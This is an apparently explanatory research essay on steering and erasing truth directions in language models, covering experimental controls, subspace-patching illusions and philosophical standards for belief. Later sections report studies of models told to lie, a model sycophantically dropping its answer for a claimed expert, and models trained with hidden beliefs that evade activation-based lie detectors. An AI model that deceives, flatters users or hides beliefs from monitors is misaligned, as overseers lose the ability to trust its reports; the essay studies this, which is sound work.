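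Δ = β₀ + β₁C + β₂P + β₃CP + ε

Δ is the change in log-probability, C is 1 for the correct ending and 0 for the random one, P is 1 for the positive push and 0 for the negative one, and ε is the residual. In the example, β₀ = −0.10, β₁ = −0.30, β₂ = 0.30 and β₃ = 0.60. The interaction term β₃ is the part of the effect that depends on both the sign of the push and whether the ending is correct. It is zero if a push raises the log-probability of both endings equally, or if the positive and negative pushes lower each ending's log-probability by the same amount.

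To compare models, they divide the absolute value of β₃ by the standard deviation of the residuals, σ̂. If σ̂ is 1.5 in the example, the result is 0.40. They call this the normalized interaction effect (NIE), but it differs from the normalized indirect effect in Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

They pooled the results over 48 combinations of 16 models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings. The table shows the results for three of the four directions they tested, at the highest strength.

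| Direction | Pooled normalized interaction effect |
|---|---|
| sAwMIL, trained to find the tokens that carry the truth signal | 0.439 |
| TTPD, which models truth and negation separately | 0.411 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 |

The fourth direction, from a classifier trained only on last tokens, fell between the mean difference and TTPD. The effects grew with steering strength, as expected if the direction matters. The pooled figures don't show the differences between models, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that not all of the models have a truth mechanism that is linearly related to the output.

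TTPD steered almost as well as sAwMIL, but its probe did much worse on other kinds of statement. A direction can therefore pass this test without representing truth in general.

The mean difference did worst here but best in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. They pushed at the end of a complete statement. The push here is an answer push, because "The city of Riga is in" is not yet true or false. A mean difference taken from the last tokens of complete statements may not suit an unfinished one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TTPD was also trained on last tokens and did better.

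The design has two weaknesses. First, a random ending is an easy control because it usually makes no sense, as well as being false. A push that made the model more confident in whatever it already expected would favour "Latvia" over a random ending, and the reverse push would do the opposite, so β₃ would be positive. Adding a plausible false ending, such as "Estonia", would make the test harder to pass. Second, the absolute value discards the sign, so a direction that made correct endings less likely would get the same score as one that made them more likely. Taking the absolute value also gives directions with no effect a positive score on average. With 400 independent measurements in each of the four cells, β₃/σ̂ has a standard error of 0.10, so such a direction would average about 0.08.

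### A route the model does not normally use

A push may also work through parts of the model that ordinarily play no role in the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem for subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. With a direction v of length 1, patching from one input into another gives

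h′ = h + [v·(h_source − h)] v

Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns a number x into the activation h = (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The output depends on the input only through h₃, since h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always zero. They call h₂ dormant because a nonzero value would change the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ unchanged. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same output that the input 5 gives. The patch works even though v doesn't carry the signal, because the difference in h₁ sets the size of the change and h₂ passes it on to the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would leave the output at 1.

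Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a shop and stops just before naming the person John gives milk to, the model predicts "Mary". It relies on a signal about which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this signal, both inside an MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) and in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

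| What they patched | Inside the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its part that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output step discards. In the residual stream, they approximated the usable part of the direction as the part that three attention heads known to matter for this task can read. Removing the rest made little difference. They also found an effective direction inside the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one there is poor evidence that the layer has learned anything about the task.

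Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is the right direction because it picks out h₃. Only its component (0, 0.4, 0.2) can affect the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along that component raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the proper change.

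That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patched activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so nothing is lost, although a footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the rescaled check also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is better than the result for the right direction. Neither version of the check identifies the misleading direction in the toy network, so the main objection still holds for that network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the usable part can point in hundreds of directions.

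Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. A measure based on log-odds can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference for that name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 47% effect from one component matters, because a few such components together would change the answer.

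The more basic disagreement is over whether the effect should be called an illusion. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is less likely, partly because random weights produce the same effect.

Additive steering doesn't depend on h₁, but it is more likely to produce an effect through the dormant entry h₂. In subspace patching, h₁ has to set the size of the change to h₂. In additive steering, the researcher sets the size, so adding (0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) is enough to produce an output of 5. Steering along any direction that later layers respond to will change the output, even if the model's own activations never vary along that direction.

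The mean difference offers some protection. For the inputs 1 and 5 it is (4, 0, 4), which leaves the dormant entry at zero, and adding it produces exactly the activation for the input 5. Directions that researchers train or optimise may change the dormant entry. In Gemma, the best probe direction steered about twice as strongly as expected from its overlap with the mean difference, so some of its effect may have come through dormant entries. Even a push along the mean difference can move activations out of their normal range if it is too long.

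Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. Marks and Tegmark steer there, but information about the statement's truth may also reach the verdict through other tokens. Another useful check is to split an effective direction into the part along the mean difference and the part perpendicular to it, then push along each at strengths that produce the same side effect. If the perpendicular part produces most of the effect on the verdict, the push is probably not imitating what happens when a statement changes from false to true.

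### Adding a signal and removing it

A successful push shows that adding the direction is sufficient to change the answer, at that strength and in those prompts, but not that the direction is necessary for the model's normal answer. To test necessity, researchers erase the direction and check whether the model can still distinguish true statements from false ones.

For a direction r of length 1, erasure replaces every statement's score along r with the same value m:

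h′ = h − (r·h − m) r

The obvious choice, m = 0, can push the model towards one verdict as well as removing the truth signal. Suppose true statements have an average score of 6 and false ones an average of 4. Setting the score to 0 moves the average true statement three times the distance between the two classes, which is a strong push towards false. Setting m to the midpoint, 5, removes the difference without favouring either verdict. When Yu and colleagues set the score to zero, the model answered "No" for true statements. A model that had only lost its truth signal should have been unable to decide.

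The choice of direction to erase also matters. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean difference was (2, 0.5) and the best probe's weights pointed along (0.5, 2). Erasing the probe direction leaves 88% of the length of the mean difference, so the model might behave almost as before. Sadeghi and Becker mention methods that erase several directions, and LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), which erases the whole subspace that linear classifiers use.

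With D_T and D_F for the average verdict scores on true and false statements, and a prime for the scores after erasure, the result is the share of the gap that remains:

G = (D_T′ − D_F′) / (D_T − D_F)

If G is 1, the model distinguishes true from false as well as before, and if G is 0, it no longer distinguishes them at all.

A model may use a direction even when G is high, because it may also store the same information elsewhere. Suppose a statement's last word and its full stop each carry a copy of this information, +1 for true and −1 for false, and the verdict score is their sum. True statements then score +2 and false ones −2. Erasing one copy changes these scores to +1 and −1, so G falls to 0.5 but every verdict stays the same. Adding 4 to that copy in a false statement still flips the verdict, because the score becomes 3 − 1 = +2, the same as for a true statement.

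Researchers who count only changed labels would miss the smaller gap. But even the gap may not shrink if other parts of the model compensate for the erased direction. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally inactive components can take over when a researcher removes another component. Erasing the direction at all the relevant tokens and layers makes this less likely but may also do more damage, so it needs a control that erases random directions, much as Tiwari and colleagues removed random features for comparison.

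### What a persuasive experiment would report

| Possible explanation | Control | Result expected if the model uses the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Any push would do | At least 19 random directions and several from shuffled labels, at equal length and equal side effect | The truth direction has the largest effect |
| Likelihood | A direction from true but unlikely and false but likely statements | Wrong translations still move towards TRUE |
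| Familiarity or recall | A familiarity direction, and negated statements of well-known facts | The familiarity direction has less effect, and false negations score low |
| Preference for the word TRUE | Reversed labels and random letters | The effect on the word TRUE reverses, and the letter for "true" becomes more likely |
| A general shift in probabilities | Both signs, with correct, plausible false and random endings | Only the correct ending gains from the positive push and loses from the negative one |
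| An unused route | Separate pushes along and perpendicular to the mean difference | The part along the mean difference does most of the work |
| A signal the model does not need | Erasure to the midpoint, with random erasures for comparison | The gap between true and false statements shrinks much more than under random erasure |

All of these controls should use the same model and test statements, with the layer and strength fixed beforehand on separate data. Otherwise, a researcher could tune the truth direction more carefully than the controls. The report should include both the change in the verdict score and the share of changed answers, because either can be large while the other is small. A failed erasure is the only result that should not lead a researcher to reject the hypothesis, since the model may hold a redundant copy of the erased information. If the model handles reversed labels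 well without steering, but the effect of steering does not reverse with the labels, that is strong evidence against the claim that the push changed how the model treats the statement.

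## What a coherent change shows about what the model believes

Suppose the push on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" passes every test so far. The verdict flips, the answers about currency and Illinois change to match, the verdict on Paris does not change, and the control directions have much weaker effects. The model's answers then depend on a state that a researcher can find and set. Whether the model believes that Chicago is in Canada while the push lasts depends on what conditions a state must meet to count as a belief. Philosophers have proposed such conditions, and steering can test whether the state meets some of them.

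### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular. She gives three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

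A probe tests the information condition. With Z for the property, h for the activation and H for uncertainty in bits, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

With equal numbers of true and false statements, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's expected loss on new statements can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true.

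To test whether a model uses this information, Harding requires an intervention that reduces the information and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read an activation, so the intervention has to make the output of every plausible, successful probe less certain. Erasing a direction comes closer to this than steering does, because steering towards true can flip a probe's output from false to true without making it less certain.

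Steering is more directly relevant to misrepresentation. Harding describes a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. Steering the model's activation for the Chicago statement deliberately creates this kind of error. If the model's later answers match those it would give if the statement were true, its later layers are using the altered activation as a sign of truth.

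*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also argues that a general account should not define representation relative to a task, which Harding's account does. The task matters a good deal for steering, because a model may use a direction to label statements but not to plan a trip.

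### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) also require a belief to fit with other beliefs and guide behaviour. A representation can meet their four standards to different degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | What steering can test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded verdicts are mostly right on statements the model should know | Nothing directly, since this needs known answers |
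| Coherence | Paraphrases agree, negations disagree, and the method works on combinations with "and" or "or" | Whether the model's answers respect these relations after a push |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Whether a direction from one subject steers verdicts on another |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Whether changing the representation changes behaviour appropriately |

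Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition. Herrmann and Levinstein consider her misrepresentation condition redundant here, because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value.

Their coherence standard applies to verdicts that a probe decodes from sentences without any intervention on the model. A probe could meet it perfectly even if the model never used the information the probe decodes. A coherent change after steering is therefore mainly evidence that the model uses that information. Marks and Tegmark also provided some evidence of uniformity when they used a direction from city statements to flip verdicts on Spanish words.

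Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because behaviour also depends on what the model is trying to do. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model that is trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs.

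One suggested test asks the model for advice that depends on a belief, rather than asking whether the belief is true. For example, the model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model relies on the belief that umbrellas keep people dry, pushing that belief towards false might make it recommend the newspaper. A bias towards the word TRUE could not produce this change. To test a belief about which country Chicago is in, the researcher could ask what currency a visitor should bring.

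### Reading the statement as the start of a story

Someone who read "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as the first line of a novel would expect the characters in Chicago to pay in Canadian dollars, and would still place Paris in France. A model that believed the statement would give the same answers, so steering may only have made the model accept the statement as a premise. Cohen and colleagues' "Imagine that" prompts had much the same effect on GPT-3.

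The problem is general. Let v(s) be 1 if statement s holds in some world and 0 if it does not. Then, for any statements s and t,

v(not s) = 1 − v(s) and v(s and t) = v(s) × v(t)

These equations hold in the real world, in a consistent novel, and in the world as a character with consistent beliefs sees it. A perfect probe for truth in the novel would have a CCS loss of zero, just like a perfect probe for real truth. Tests of logical relations alone therefore cannot show which of these worlds a direction tracks.

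This is the main objection Levinstein and Herrmann raised in 2023 against probes trained for coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein restate it with examples such as "sentence is true at world w" and "sentence is believed by most Westerners", and note that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument, also in 2023. Labels do not solve the problem, because the simple facts Marks and Tegmark used are also widely believed.

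Majority opinion can be incoherent. Suppose Anna accepts two statements, Ben accepts only the first and Carla accepts only the second. A majority accepts each statement, but only Anna accepts both. A direction for majority opinion could therefore break the rule for "and" where a truth direction would not. For simple facts about cities, though, such cases are probably too rare to help tell the two directions apart.

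### Truth as a sign of reliable text

The way models learn gives some reason to take these alternatives seriously. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a truth signal can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each event mentioned. Of the mentions whose status was certain, 2.09% were false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

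A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next one better. To study this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. With probability ρ, both facts were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible answers, knowing which case applies reduces the loss on the second fact by

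H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, the model learned a direction that separated true sequences from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the direction appeared only after about 7,500. At that point, the model also became less confident in its memorised facts when they followed a false statement.

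In this experiment, "truth" means the claim about a subject that appears most often in the training data. If a misconception appeared more often than the correct fact, the model would treat the misconception as true. The signal also applies to the text as a whole, because it controls how much the model relies on its memorised facts in the text that follows.

If a real model's truth direction worked only in this way, pushing the false statement in the Chicago test towards true would make the text seem reliable, so the model should become more confident that people in Chicago pay in US dollars. If the push instead changed the model's belief about Chicago, the answer should shift towards Canadian dollars. The currency question can therefore distinguish a changed belief from a general signal of reliability. An unfinished statement such as "The capital of Japan is" can also distinguish them, because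 a reliability signal should make "Tokyo" more likely, whereas a changed belief about Chicago should have no effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language someone speaks. The model was about 4.5 times as likely to give the correct answer after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding three times the mean difference to every activation at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again after false sentences. We would expect this from either a truth signal or a reliability signal, because the addition changed the activations on the false sentences as well as on the one the model had to complete. The researchers say their mechanism is probably one of several, and they think real models are unlikely to work in exactly the same way.

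### When a model lies or plays a character

Models can also give false answers because a prompt tells them to, so the truth signal might follow either the facts or the answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had two models judge statements under prompts that told them to be honest, told them to be deceptive, or were neutral. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged simple affirmative statements correctly 97% of the time under the neutral prompt and 10% of the time under the deceptive one.

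Linear probes could predict the answer under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. But the sparse autoencoder features in Llama were similar under honest and neutral instructions and changed sharply under deceptive ones, especially between layers 10 and 16. Some features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. Their probes can't show this, because the team trained a separate probe for each prompt. When a model always lies, the statements it will call TRUE are exactly the false ones, so a probe could be detecting either the facts or the answer the model is about to give.

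They did not run a causal test, but pushing a statement along the truth direction could provide one. A model that has been told to lie should label the false Chicago statement TRUE. Pushing the statement towards true should change this answer to FALSE if the direction encodes what the model takes to be true, but leave it at TRUE if the direction encodes the model's answer.

In two experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements transferred badly to other kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the sycophancy experiment, Llama-3.3-70B abandoned its own answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the expectation-inverted experiment, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the instruction and counted as lies.

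A probe for literal truth should rank the expectation-inverted statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while a probe for honesty in context should score near 1. The ordinary probes scored 0.55, which fits neither, possibly because they combine several properties that the instruction separates. For sycophancy, chat training seems to cause part of the problem, since similar probes reached 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model but only 0.62 in the chat version.

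In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight published probes follow the character a model is playing. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some written as an ordinary assistant and some as characters such as a flat-earther or a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer. Many of the probes failed to identify the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers both appeared under the character's prompt.

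They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with the likelihood of the text, a character's belief or compliance with an instruction. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with instructions. Better training data can therefore remove some of a probe's confusion between truth and these other properties before a researcher steers with it.

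### Prompts that separate the readings

Steering can help distinguish truth from the alternatives if the prompt makes them conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues use a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. A steering experiment could have Nora write "Chicago is in Canada" in her diary while packing for a trip to Chicago. The researcher would ask the model which country Chicago is in and which currency Nora will bring. Without steering, the model should answer the United States and Canadian dollars. The researcher then steers at the diary entry and asks each question in a separate run.

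| Steered statement | Push | Question | Direction for truth | Direction for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago is in Canada", in Nora's diary | Towards true | Which country is Chicago in? | Changes to Canada | Stays the United States |
| Same | Towards false | Which currency will Nora bring? | Stays Canadian dollars | Changes to US dollars |
| "Chicago is in Canada", in a novel | Towards true | Which country is the real Chicago in? | Changes to Canada | Stays the United States |
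| Same | Towards false | Which currency do people in the novel's Chicago use? | Stays Canadian dollars | Changes to US dollars |
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" | Towards false | Do many people believe this? | Stays yes | Changes to no |

The alternative is Nora's belief in the first two rows, what the novel treats as given in the next two, and common opinion in the last. The Great Wall statement is useful because it is a popular misconception. If a model already rejects the statement, steering further towards false should change what the model says about other people's opinions only if the direction encodes those opinions.

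The activation at the full stop of "Nora believes that Chicago is in Canada" may encode whether the whole sentence is true. Pushing that activation towards false could then make the model answer that Nora doesn't believe Chicago is in Canada, which would look like evidence for the character reading. Writing the false claim as a separate sentence in the diary makes this less likely.

### Whether the word "belief" matters

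Some critics deny that language models can have beliefs, because a model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training objective doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

A researcher can learn something from steering without settling whether the model's internal state deserves to be called a belief. If steering along one direction changes verdicts, currency answers and travel advice as expected, for many subjects and prompts, the researcher can predict and control part of the model's behaviour. This fits the practical aim of Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask how useful it is to think of a representation as a belief.

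The choice between readings still matters in practice, because a monitor that followed the active character's beliefs would accept a conspiracy theorist's claims as sincere when the model played one. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity by defining a model's default belief as the position the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check this by sampling five answers to each question. A steering study could make a similarly specific claim, for example that a direction controls the assistant's default view of where cities are and that this view affects its travel advice.

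### Coherent answers can be wrong

A successful push on the Chicago statement makes the model give coherent answers that fit a false statement, which shows that coherence does not make a belief correct. Ten logically independent statements have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent combinations of truth values, and only one is correct.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not accept both that it is even and that it is odd. Because the test does not rely on the truth, passing it does not show which answer is right.

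Likewise, a coherent change in the vault example would not show whether the diamond is still there. To find out, a researcher would need to know how accurate the state had been in cases that people could check, and would need a reason to expect it to work the same way here. Truth probes have failed on sycophantic lying, which is a reason not to assume this uniformity.

### Why a null result does not rule out belief

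A push can fail because of a poor direction, the wrong layer or a redundant copy of the signal. It can also fail because the model has a firm belief that the push did not change. For example, the model learned in training that Chicago is in the United States, and its weights still store this fact during the push. When asked about the currency, it may use the stored fact instead of the altered sentence, which would leave its answer unchanged.

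A model may also track truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. So a direction that works for cities but not for arithmetic is evidence against a single representation of belief, but not against the model having beliefs.

A general truth direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly between subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on each, even though probes trained on one kind often failed on others. The narrower training data had not been enough to find a general direction. Such a direction may still have little influence on the model's answers, since steering along a domain-general one slightly favoured the wrong answers.

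*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told models to lie, detectors that used activations or token probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but their performance fell sharply on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection process favoured beliefs that were visible there. By a reasonable standard, these models had beliefs that activation probes largely missed. The experiment didn't test steering, but a researcher who steered along directions from those probes would start with the same weakness.

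How much a null result should count depends on how often the test succeeds when a belief is present. Let d be that probability, and f the probability that the test succeeds when there is no belief. A failed test multiplies the odds that the model has the belief by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

If f is 0.05, a failed test lowers the probability that the model holds a belief from 50% to about 34% when d is 0.5, and to about 10% when d is 0.9. Researchers could estimate d by running the whole steering test on models like Cooney's, where they have other evidence of what the model believes.
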